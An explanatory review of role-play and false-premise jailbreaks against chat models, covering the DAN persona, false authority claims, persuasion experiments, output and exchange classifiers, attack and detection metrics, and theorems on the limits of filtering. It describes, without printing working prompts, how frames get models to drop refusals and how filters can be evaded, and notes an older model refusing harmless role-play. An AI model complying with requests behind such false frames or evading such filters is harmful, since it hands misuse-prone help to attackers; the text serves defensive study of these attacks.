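# Role-play and false-premise attacks on language models, and how well output filters stop them

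## What the attacks are and which safeguards they target

Role-play and false-premise attacks are ways of getting a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give help it would normally refuse. The attacker states the request in plain words but puts it in a false context, by giving the model a character to play, placing the request inside a story, or lying about who is asking and why. Developers train their models to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also run separate filters that check the user's message, the model's answer or both. A false context can defeat the training without defeating the filters, so it matters which safeguard a study tested.

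### How a chat model learns to refuse

After pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model does not refuse any requests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training as a prediction exercise: the developer cuts a passage off at some point, and the model has to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Repeating this over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, produces a model that can continue almost any passage, including toxic ones. When OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant, it added a supervised stage in which the model learned to imitate answers written by paid workers. In the last stage, preference training, people score or rank alternative answers, and the training moves the model towards the ones they preferred.

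Refusal comes mainly from preference training, which rewards answers that follow the user's instructions but also answers that decline instructions likely to hurt someone. Anthropic collected these two kinds of judgement separately. Some workers chose the most helpful and honest answer, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and ranked them. The two aims conflict on borderline requests, a problem researchers call competing objectives.

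Refusal training withholds the abilities a model picked up in pre-training but does not erase them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which treats attacks on AI applications as the stages of a malware campaign, calls the trained refusal a privilege boundary, a term from computer security.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give help that its training taught it to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, defines the term similarly, as an adversarial prompt that circumvents refusal training. A 2026 Anthropic post on the cybersecurity classifiers of its model Claude Fable 5 uses the word more broadly, for unusual prompting that gets past a model's safeguards in general, including filters. The difference causes confusion when a prompt gets the model to comply but an output filter catches the response,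 because this is a jailbreak in OpenAI's sense but a failed attempt in Anthropic's.

### Two kinds of false context

The frame is the context that an attacker puts around a request. In a role-based attack, the attacker has the model speak as a character, or within a fiction, to which its usual rules seem not to apply. In a false-premise attack, the frame is an untrue claim about the user, the purpose or the situation.

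Suppose a shop accepts returns for thirty days, and a customer wants its chatbot to refund a year-old kettle. In a role-play attack, the customer could ask the chatbot to play a clerk in a shop that has no rules on refunds, and then ask the clerk for the money. In a false-premise attack, the customer could claim to be the shop's regional manager, checking that the refund desk works, and ask for the same refund. In both cases only the context is false, and anyone who read the conversation could tell what the customer wants.

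Role-play and false-premise attacks differ in one respect that matters for defence. A false premise could have been true. A real regional manager would type the same words as an impostor, so the text alone can't show which of them sent it. Anthropic makes this point about security work, where breaking into a system is routine for a tester hired and authorised to do it and a crime for anyone else. Role-play involves no such hidden fact, because nobody believes the fictional shop without rules exists. The only question is whether the answer would do harm outside the story.

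Other attacks on language models target something other than the context. Disguised text hides the request itself, for example by encoding it, so that a check misses it but the model can still read it. An automatic search produces machine-optimised strings, which often mean nothing to a human reader. Prompt injection plants text that overrides the instructions of an application's developer or user. It works because the model does not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text.

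Prompt injections and jailbreaks are easy to confuse. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that classifies injection attacks in a scheme called PIAtlas, defines a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, the overriding of trusted instructions. An attack can be both. Getting a translation tool to write computer code is only an injection, since the code harms no one. A role-play prompt sent to a model with no developer instructions can be a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no trusted instructions to override. By this test the kettle examples are strictly injections, since the refund rule is the shop's and not part of the model's safety training. A jailbreak could use the same kind of prompt to request something that safety training covers.

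### Names in the literature

Researchers have classified these attacks in several incompatible ways. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) offers one of the early classifications. Three of its authors sorted real prompts independently, then compared notes and arrived at ten patterns in three groups. The largest group, *pretending*, contains prompts that change the background of a conversation while keeping its intention. It includes both asking the model to play a character and presenting the request as a scientific experiment, so it covers role-based and false-premise attacks alike.

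*Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term *virtualization* instead, meaning a simulated environment or character whose own rules contradict the model's. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, tried to reconcile the vocabularies. They group pretending, virtualization and *cognitive hacking* into one family, *impersonation attacks and fictional scenarios*. They also include false research purposes in that family, under "benign context framing", but classify false claims of authority separately, under persuasion. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, use the term *scenario nesting* and classify it as obfuscation, along with paraphrase and encryption, presumably because an invented scenario conceals the user's aim even when the wording of the request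 remains legible.

PIAtlas, which has six classes, draws the clearest line between role-based and false-premise attacks. It classifies giving the model a persona or describing a fictional world as *scenario framing*, and a human claiming a role or citing a real-world purpose as *social engineering*. Damianakis and Psounis accept that the two classes could reasonably be merged, although this would lose the distinction between changing the situation and giving the model a reason to comply. They would merge them if research showed that models handle both in one decision.

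Some attacks are hard to classify under any scheme. For example, the claim that the model is now running in a special mode without restrictions is a false premise in the ordinary sense, but PIAtlas counts it as scenario framing, and both Liu and colleagues and Giarrusso and colleagues put it in a separate group, privilege escalation. Attackers also combine techniques, so Damianakis and Psounis label stretches of text rather than whole attacks. In their benchmark sample, the median attack template drew on two of the six classes, and 38.3% of templates drew on only one. Those templates come from collections of prompt injections, and the proportions among jailbreaks may well be different.

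People sometimes describe these attacks as "duping" a model, but that is not a settled technical term. It also implies that the model holds a mistaken belief, which classifying prompts cannot establish.

### The first personas

The best-known role-based attack, and one of the oldest, is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a prompt that tells ChatGPT to behave as a character supposedly free of its rules. Users shared versions of it in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many variants followed in 2023. Liu and colleagues gathered 78 prompts from a public website up to late April of that year, and all but two used pretending in some form. OpenAI responded with stricter rules against such prompts, but this did not end the practice, because the same thing can be said in many ways. The same study did find GPT-4 more resistant than the older GPT-3.5.

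The DAN prompt is now obsolete. Vendors keep updating their models and filters, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that any particular jailbreak loses its effect over time, even though the general weakness remains. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks attacks down into components, still gives DAN as its example of persona adoption, but a success rate measured on the ChatGPT of early 2023 is poor evidence about a current model. Even neighbouring generations can differ widely. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

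### One exchange, layer by layer

Trained refusal is only one of the safeguards in a deployed system. A user might lie about their job and then ask for instructions the model is trained to refuse, such as how to make a toxic compound.

An input filter checks the message before the model answers. It is usually a smaller language model trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. Because there is no answer yet, the filter has to use the wording of the request and the user's claim to estimate what a compliant answer would contain. It cannot look up the user's job to verify a claim about it.

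If the message gets through, the model processes it together with the earlier conversation and any hidden instructions from the application's developer. The model may then refuse, as it was trained to do. This tendency to refuse is part of the model rather than a separate component, and it is the safeguard that a false frame directly targets. The model can also give a response that falls between full compliance and outright refusal. OpenAI grades its models on "safe completions", meaning answers and actions that its policies allow, and separately measures how often they turn away legitimate requests.

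An output filter then checks the answer, before or while the user receives it. The simplest kind reads only the answer, which mostly leaves out the user's claim about their job. A working procedure for a toxic compound is the same text whoever asked for it. But some answers are hard to interpret without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that attackers could exploit this weakness in the company's earlier filters.

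Their remedy was an exchange classifier, a filter that judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first assesses the user's message alone, then evaluates the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes. It judges each batch in the context of everything before it, so it can intervene before the answer is complete. Reading the whole exchange helps the classifier judge answers that look harmless on their own, but it also exposes the classifier to the frame again, including the false claim.

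Real systems do not always stack these layers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output filters with the exchange classifier, then split its work into two stages to reduce computation. The first stage uses little computation and screens all traffic, while a stronger second stage examines only what the first flags, about a tenth of the total in one version. In their final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text itself.

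When a safeguard flags an exchange, the system may block it or substitute a stock reply. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a softer response, in which the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, when a classifier fires.

Some safeguards operate beyond a single exchange. OpenAI lists offline detection and threat disruption, and Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls. Access controls are the only layer that can check a claim about the user against something other than the user's own words. Damianakis and Psounis list verifying authority outside the prompt as a countermeasure to social engineering. For scenario framing, they list limits on personas and training the model to respond the same way whatever the frame. Anthropic blocks high-risk security work on Fable 5 for everyone until it can better restrict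 access to known good actors.

### Four measures, on a hundred invented attempts

Xin and colleagues write the basic pipeline as Filter(LLM(Filter(*P*))), where *P* is the prompt. One filter acts on the prompt, the model answers what comes through, and a second filter acts on the answer. Three of the usual measures describe attacks on this pipeline, and a fourth describes the burden it places on ordinary users.

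- The **attack success rate** is the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields an answer judged harmful. The judge is commonly another language model. In its basic form this measure ignores the filters.
- The **detection rate** is the share of attack attempts that a filter flags. Researchers measure it separately on inputs and on outputs.
- The **pass rate** is the share of attempts that neither the input filter nor the output filter flags.
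- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless exchanges that a filter wrongly flags.

A tester might make 100 attempts, each with a harmful request inside a false frame. To measure the model and both filters in one run, the tester lets the model answer all 100 and runs each filter on every attempt, including those the other filter flagged.

| Flagged by | Harmful answer | Refusal or harmless answer | Total |
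|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Input filter only | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Output filter only | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Neither | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model gave 40 harmful answers, so the attack success rate is 40%. The input detection rate is 55% (20 + 35) and the output detection rate is 35% (20 + 15). The pass rate is 30%. Subtracting both detection rates from 100% would give too low a figure, because it would double-count the 20 attempts that tripped both filters.

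The output filter caught 33 of the 40 harmful answers, or 82.5%. Its detection rate is only 35% because the denominator includes every attempt, even those the model refused, where there was nothing harmful to catch. This measure therefore makes an output filter look worse when the model itself refuses more attacks.

The pass rate, by contrast, overstates how often attacks succeed. Thirty attempts went through unflagged, but in 26 of them the user got a refusal or a harmless answer. Xin and colleagues therefore count an attack on the whole system as successful only if it escapes both filters and the answer still serves the harmful goal. By this measure, 4 of the 100 attempts succeeded, a tenth of the rate for the model without filters.

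Even a 4% success rate can be a lot, because attackers may try again. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, about 87%. Real attempts are not independent. An adaptive attacker, who changes approach after seeing what the defence blocks, may do better, while a provider that notices the pattern may close the account before the attacker can make all 50 attempts. In some of its tests, OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts by giving the attacker *n* attempts and crediting the model only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them.

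The table contains no harmless exchanges, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that a filter wrongly flags. That requires a second set of harmless exchanges, and the result depends largely on which set is chosen. Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, which is a hard test because the filter can't distinguish them by topic alone. Cunningham and colleagues instead report that their final system would refuse 0.05% of real production traffic. This figure isn't comparable to a false positive rate on paired prompts, because most everyday traffic has nothing to do with weapons and some of the flagged 0.05% may have been harmful.

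Lowering the threshold at which a filter fires raises both its detection rate and its false positive rate. At the extreme, a filter that flags everything detects every attack but also flags every harmless request. Anthropic deliberately went some way toward that extreme when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting that many users with ordinary questions would get the weaker model. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on finer-grained rules, and in its tests the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

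## Theoretical arguments about frames and filters

A model keeps the abilities that safety training teaches it to withhold, so the main question is why a false frame makes it stop refusing. Two explanations from 2023 still shape the research. One looks at conflicts and gaps in training, while the other treats everything a model writes as the speech of some character.

### Conflicts and gaps in training

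Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two faults in safety training. One is *competing objectives*. They argue that models are trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and that a jailbreak sets safety against the other two objectives, which then penalise a refusal. Role-based attacks do this with detailed instructions for playing a character. Instruction following favours obeying them, and pre-training favours text that fits the character, which a polite refusal usually doesn't.

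The other fault is *mismatched generalization*. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pre-training, so a model has many abilities that no safety example covers. It may comply with a harmful request in an unfamiliar form because its training never linked that form to refusal. Wei and colleagues mostly illustrate this with disguised text. A frame could succeed for the same reason if most safety examples were bare requests and few included a story or job title.

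The two faults call for different remedies. More varied safety examples should narrow a gap, but they leave a conflict between objectives in place.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea of competing objectives by changing only the part of two attacks that was meant to create the conflict. On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other. This is fair evidence that the conflict matters, but the sample is small and neither attack was a role-play. The researchers describe their confirmation as indirect because they had no access to the training of these proprietary models.

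Their role-play results fit the idea of a gap better. With one popular role-play prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 97% of the requests and GPT-4 to 75%, but Claude v1.3 gave none. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. However, Claude also refused a harmless control question inside the same kind of frame, so the training seems to have taught it to refuse role-play whether or not the answer would do harm. For every harmful request, at least one other attack in the study still worked on Claude.

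Wei and colleagues did not expect scale alone to fix either fault. The kind of preference training used for GPT-4 also penalises a model for drifting too far from its pre-trained version, so the training objective contains some conflict at any model size. Larger models also gain abilities that safety training then has to cover. OpenAI's figures for its two recent models show that resistance has improved a good deal since then, but developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

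### The model as a player of characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the base model, before any preference training. Such a model computes the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. A developer can turn it into a chatbot by putting hidden text before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant, like the opening of a play script. The most plausible continuation is then whatever that assistant would write. But the user's messages become part of the same script. They add to the developer's brief description and can override it, so the character may drift far from the one the developer described.

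The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor chooses a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show the difference. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, and then asks what it is. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies, because it never chose one. In the same way, a conversation leaves a range of characters possible, and each new line narrows the range.

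"Role-Play with Large Language Models" concludes that a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down". On this view, a jailbreak brings out another of the many characters that the training text supports. It doesn't uncover the model's real nature, because there is no authentic voice underneath the assistant.

The paper deliberately sets aside preference training, which commercial chatbots have gone through. A natural extension of its argument is that this training makes one character the default, a helpful assistant who declines harmful requests, and leaves the other characters available. Research on the "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's activations associated with the default character, has since tried to measure whether training does this inside a model.

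If the role-play account is right, a frame should change more than whether the model refuses. The model's tone, professed opinions and statements about itself should shift together, even on harmless questions, and the shift should build up over a conversation. If competing objectives are the cause, the model could stop refusing but keep its usual manner, and attacks could work without involving a character. Wei and colleagues found several attacks that worked without one, so a change of character can't explain every jailbreak, though it may still explain the role-based ones.

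The difference between the role-play and competing-objectives accounts is clearer for false-premise attacks. When someone falsely claims to be a nurse, the model can answer without taking on another persona, because the helpful assistant already answers nurses' questions. The role-play account therefore explains little beyond the assistant being a trusting character. The competing-objectives account explains the answer somewhat better, since a respectable purpose makes the request look more like those the model was rewarded for answering in training. Under both accounts, the answer is a failure, but if nearly everyone who makes the claim really is a nurse, answering may be the right policy.

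### When nobody can check the claim

Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the same message, claiming to be a locksmith and asking how to open a certain lock without its key. 980 of them are telling the truth and 20 are burglars. Because the messages are identical, the model has to treat both groups alike.

If an answer is worth 1 unit to an honest locksmith and does 9 units of harm, on average, when it goes to a burglar, answering all 980 locksmiths and 20 burglars produces 980 units of benefit and 180 of harm, a net gain of 800. If the average harm is 99 units instead, the total harm is 1,980 and answering everyone produces a net loss of 1,000. Refusing everyone has a net value of zero in both cases.

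More generally, let *q* be the share of dishonest askers, *b* the benefit of each honest answer and *h* the harm of each misused one. The expected value of answering is

(1 − *q*)*b* − *qh*,

which is positive only if *q* < *b* / (*b* + *h*). Above that share, answering does more harm than good. With *b* set at 1, the threshold falls quickly as the harm grows:

| Harm per misused answer (*h*) | Dishonest share at which answering breaks even |
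|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

When *h* is much larger than *b*, multiplying the harm by ten cuts the tolerable share to roughly a tenth of what it was. Answering only a random fraction of requests changes the size of the gain or loss but never its sign, so the best policy is either to answer everyone or to refuse everyone.

Both quantities should count only what the answer adds. If libraries carry a book on opening this lock, a refusal hardly slows the burglars down, so *h* is small, but the locksmiths don't gain much from the chatbot either.

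Real locksmiths have more reason than burglars to mention their trade, but anyone can type the claim, so it is useful evidence only as long as nobody gains by faking it. Suppose that mentioning the trade is optional, and that half of the 980 locksmiths mention it but only 2 of the 20 burglars do. Among the 492 people who make the claim, the dishonest share is 0.4%, so at a harm of 99 units it is worth answering them. If the burglars learn that the claim works and all 20 start making it, the dishonest share rises to 20 out of 510, or 3.9%, and answering does more harm than good. The claim is then mild evidence against the person making it, because the dishonest share among all askers is only 2%. If the remaining locksmiths also start to mention their trade, the share returns to 2% and the claim carries no information.

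One solution is to decide whether to answer based on what the answer would enable. For the most dangerous answers, the threshold is so low that no story could plausibly bring the share of dishonest users below it, so the system refuses everyone. For answers with little potential for harm, it helps everyone. The user's story affects neither decision, so lying gains the user nothing. OpenAI's output-centred safety training applies the same idea to the model itself by training it on the safety of its answers.

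Such a rule hurts honest people in between, such as the 980 locksmiths who get no help because of 20 burglars. Access controls, such as checking professional credentials, would help a lot there. Fiction is easier to handle, because a novelist whose character opens a lock rarely needs a method that works.

### The case for judging the answer

An output filter can apply this rule separately from the model. A frame works on the model because the model has to follow instructions and continue the conversation in a fitting way. A filter only has to classify text, and the simplest kind receives only the model's answer, not the request to play a character or the locksmith's claim. The attacker can't write to this filter directly, because all its input comes from the model. For the attack to succeed, the answer must still contain the information the attacker wants.

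A frame that works on the model should therefore give little help against the filter. If this is right, a filter should flag harmful answers at about the same rate whether or not a frame produced them. But the rates may differ somewhat, because the filter is usually a language model too and is also subject to mismatched generalization, so a dangerous procedure in the middle of a short story may be unlike anything in its training data. Wei and colleagues also argue for *safety-capability parity*, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they guard. A weaker filter may be unable to interpret an answer that the model can write and the user can read.

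Better classification can't solve the problem of dual-use answers, such as a lock-opening method that is useful to both locksmiths and burglars. A filter that judges only the answer ignores the user's story, but the provider still has to guess what share of the people asking are dishonest and how much harm they could do. Any threshold it then sets will block some honest users or help some dishonest ones.

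Some answers are harmful only in context. "Tuesday, after six" could be a reply about when a shop is quiet or about when a family is away from home. An exchange classifier can tell these apart because its input includes the question as well as the answer. That input also includes the frame, so red-teamers have to test how easily a frame can mislead the classifier.

Users can also assemble something harmful from answers that are each innocent and come from separate conversations, as *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes. A filter that checks one exchange at a time has nothing to flag. As the researchers concede, such users have to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, and people who know that much may not need the help. How much a model adds will vary with the kind of harm. Monitoring an account across conversations looks more promising than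 building a better classifier.

### A limit on alignment

Several groups have tried to prove that safeguards of this kind must fail. Their theorems cover different safeguards under different assumptions, and most have little to do with frames.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the trained model itself, without filters. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and treat the model as a mixture of two components:

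P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. This is close to a mathematical version of the role-play account. Wolf and colleagues cite work that describes models as a superposition of personas.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero, however small. The bad component must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And the two components must remain distinguishable, in the sense that each further sentence from the bad component gives, on average, more than a fixed amount β of evidence about which component wrote it. Under these assumptions there is always a prompt that brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ, or below it. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

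(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

Because the formula depends on the logarithm of α, training that makes the bad behaviour much rarer only slightly increases the number of sentences an attacker needs. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives just under five sentences if α is one in a billion. If better training cuts α a thousandfold, to one in a trillion, it gives a little over six. These values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for models in Meta's LLaMA family.

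They also considered how common defences change the length of text an attacker needs. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation increases it in proportion to the instruction's own length. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best one adds only (log *n*)/β sentences, although this defence always has to deliver an answer, whereas an output filter can block them all. In a conversation, the model's early refusals also make the attacker need more text. The role-play account suggests the same, since each refusal becomes part of the script.

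In experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, the model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, in line with the theory. But there is no natural way to extract the components of a real model, so the researchers used separately fine-tuned models instead. They also tested traits such as agreeableness, and a component can score very badly on such a trait without having the chemistry knowledge needed to give a correct procedure for making a weapon. The theorem is best read as a reason to doubt that training can make refusal reliable by making harmful behaviour rare.

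*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) characterises the best result that any alignment method could achieve with a given base model and a given measure of good behaviour. Developers could use this limit to see how much a model could still improve, but it doesn't show whether some prompt will break the model.

### Limits on filters

Glukhov and colleagues have two theoretical results about filters that judge text by its meaning. One applies Rice's theorem to models that write code, showing that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted class. They acknowledge that this strictly holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory, but point to malware detection as a sign that the problem is also hard in practice.

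Their other result also holds for answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can re-express its answer in any reversible form the user specifies, that the filter has no information about which forms the user can decode, and that a re-expressed answer is as forbidden as the original. Under these assumptions, a filter that checks only the output must permit everything or nothing, since any text might stand for a forbidden one.

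This standard is demanding because it doesn't allow a filter even occasional mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the result doesn't cover filters that read the user's message together with the answer, and they didn't consider methods that look inside the model. The result therefore doesn't apply to Anthropic's exchange classifiers and linear probes, although splitting harm over several conversations remains a problem for them. The researchers recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and relying more on access controls and user monitoring.

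Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove limits on input and output filters. Their main theorem is about input filters. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The restriction to fast filters is reasonable, because a filter as powerful as the model would take a lot of computation and would itself need checking.

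The theorem about output filters is stronger in one respect, since it also covers filters that run for longer than the model. For any model, there exist a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard of harm while the system is running. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind harder cases, such as a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. The harm in a clear recipe for a toxic compound is easier to recognise.

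Both theorems show only that some model with this property exists, not that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 is one. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million by exploiting what had looked like a theoretical edge case in contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. The comparison is a fair warning, but the Ethereum flaw was already present in working software, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a model like the one in the proof.

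They conclude more broadly that filters outside the model can't make it safe, because judgment requires access to the model's internals. This reasoning supports filters that read activations as much as it counts against filters that read only text.

The results on filters also have less to do with frames than they may seem to, because they depend on text whose meaning the filter can't recover or harm that it can't recognise. A role-play or a false premise usually leaves both the request and the answer in plain words.

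### Do the discoveries of late 2026 matter?

The two main theorems of Ball and colleagues assume that *time-lock puzzles* exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Two further theorems, about input filters for models that cooperate with malicious users, cover a wider range of filters and need weaker assumptions. They assume one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, if the user and the model share a secret, and public-key encryption if they don't.

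All of these assumptions are unproved. Cryptographers trust a scheme because attempts to break it have failed, and Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing strengthens the field. Goldwasser also co-wrote Ball's paper.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. The refutation doesn't affect the filter theorems. Ball and colleagues don't assume the hypothesis, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm doesn't speed up the whole class of hard problems to which 3-SAT belongs.

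The second discovery is harder to assess. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect the time-lock puzzle that Ball and colleagues work out in detail. That puzzle uses the same kind of large numbers as RSA, a widely used encryption method.

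Even if they do, the theorems may still hold, because any secure time-lock puzzle might work. Ball and colleagues discuss extending their main proof to other puzzles, and they cite recent ones based on a version of *learning with errors*, a problem that cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, several of which rely on related problems. This is encouraging for the newer puzzles but doesn't show that they are secure, since they use their own version of the assumption. One result doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption. If a user and a model share a long enough secret, they can hide a single harmful prompt from every input filter.

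Whether time-lock puzzles are secure matters little to anyone running a filter today. If every known puzzle turned out to be breakable, the main theorems would lose their support, but existing filters would catch no more attacks than they do now.

### Worst cases and failure rates

None of these theorems gives the failure rate of a real filter. A proof that perfect filtering is impossible is consistent with a filter that misses one harmful answer in ten and with one that misses one in ten thousand, but the difference matters greatly to a provider. Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as an example of the difficulty, but it also shows that imperfect filters can be useful. Companies run malware detectors because they stop a great deal of malware, even though no program can identify all of it.

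A weakness of this reply is that attackers don't choose their prompts at random. An adaptive attacker looks for the rare failures that barely affect an average. A low failure rate on a fixed list of old attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of the failure rate on future ones. Providers need to know how much skill and time it takes to find a failure, and whether the answer that gets through is still useful to the attacker.

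The theorems differ a good deal in what an attack requires. Wolf and colleagues' result suggests that overcoming trained refusal may take only a few sentences. Assembling harm from innocent answers requires no special model, but the attacker needs some expertise. The main theorems of Ball and colleagues require a model with very unusual behaviour, and they are the least informative about someone who tells a chatbot a false story and asks for a plain answer.

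## Experiments that compare the same request with and without a frame

The most direct way to find out how a false story, or frame, affects a chatbot is to make the same request many times with and without it and compare the answers. If nothing else differs, the frame must be responsible for any change. However, it is hard to keep everything else the same and to decide which answers count as harmful.

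### What a control has to match

A customer might claim to be a shop's regional manager to get its chatbot to refund an old kettle. Adding the claim also makes the message longer and perhaps more polite, so if the chatbot then grants the refund more often, any of these changes could be the reason. A better control than the request without the claim is a message of the same length and tone in which the customer claims to be the regional manager's neighbour.

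Comparing the framed request with the bare one is still useful because it measures the effect of the whole message, which a provider wants to know. But the other comparison measures something different, and the two can give very different results.

A chatbot's output is partly random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it a minute later. Testers therefore have to test each version of a request several times, with the same model, settings and hidden instructions.

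Testers also need to try a harmless request inside the same frame. Otherwise, a model that refuses all role-play looks safe, as Claude v1.3 would have in the 2023 experiments of Wei and colleagues. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests refusals on biology prompts, makes the opposite check by including requests that a model should refuse, with an explicit harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose. If a model answers those too, its willingness to help with ambiguous requests is not evidence of good judgement.

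*The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tests cases close to the kettle example. A language model reviews requests such as retail and insurance claims. It receives the written criteria, a sheet of verified facts and a note from the customer, which the prompt labels as unverified. In every case that the model should reject, exactly one required item is missing, such as a receipt. The experimenters change only the note. Two other models labelled all the cases without seeing the intended answers, and the experimenters kept only the cases where both models' labels matched those answers.

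The instructions also define in advance what counts as a mistake. This reviewer may use only verified facts, so an approval based on the note is wrong even if the customer is honest. The experimenters found that reviewers can favour unverified claims sent separately. They caution against comparing a false fact directly with other tactics, because only the false fact can supply what is missing from the paperwork.

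### The Wharton persuasion experiments

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven principles of persuasion that work on people, including authority, reciprocity and scarcity, also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The principles come from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. Some of the prompts use a false premise, such as an invented endorsement or deadline, while others only flatter the model.

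The user asked for either an insult or instructions for making lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. For each principle and request, the team wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context. In the authority pair, both prompts mentioned someone who had supposedly promised that the model would help, and only that person's standing changed. The team ran each of the 28 prompts 1,000 times on GPT-4o mini and used another model run to judge whether it had complied. GPT-4o mini complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

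The control average combines very different rates. For the lidocaine request, the rate ranged from 0.7% for the bare question to 99.9% for a control that added a few sentences without using the principle. The persuasive version of that control could hardly do better. Wording that the experimenters regarded as neutral could therefore change the model's behaviour as much as any principle did. The rise from 33% to 72% is a fair summary of these prompts, but GPT-4o mini granted the two bare requests less often than the 33% average, at 0.7% and 18.8%.

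When Meincke and colleagues added more insults and drugs to their tests, the average rise in compliance from persuasion fell from 39 percentage points to 28. In their pilot on the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance only from 23% to 33%. The pilot's figures exclude 22 of the 49 combinations of principle and request, where the control always succeeded or neither version ever did. Persuasion couldn't raise compliance in those 22, so the average rise over all 49 was at most about 6 points.

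Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the experiment on newer models that reason before they answer. They dropped the insult and sampled regulated substances more systematically. After a pilot, they chose six substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
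|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Requests | An insult and one drug | Six regulated substances |
| Conversations | 28,000 | 126,000 |
| Grading | Yes or no | Three levels |
| Compliance, control | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| Compliance, persuasive version | 72.0% | 51.3% |

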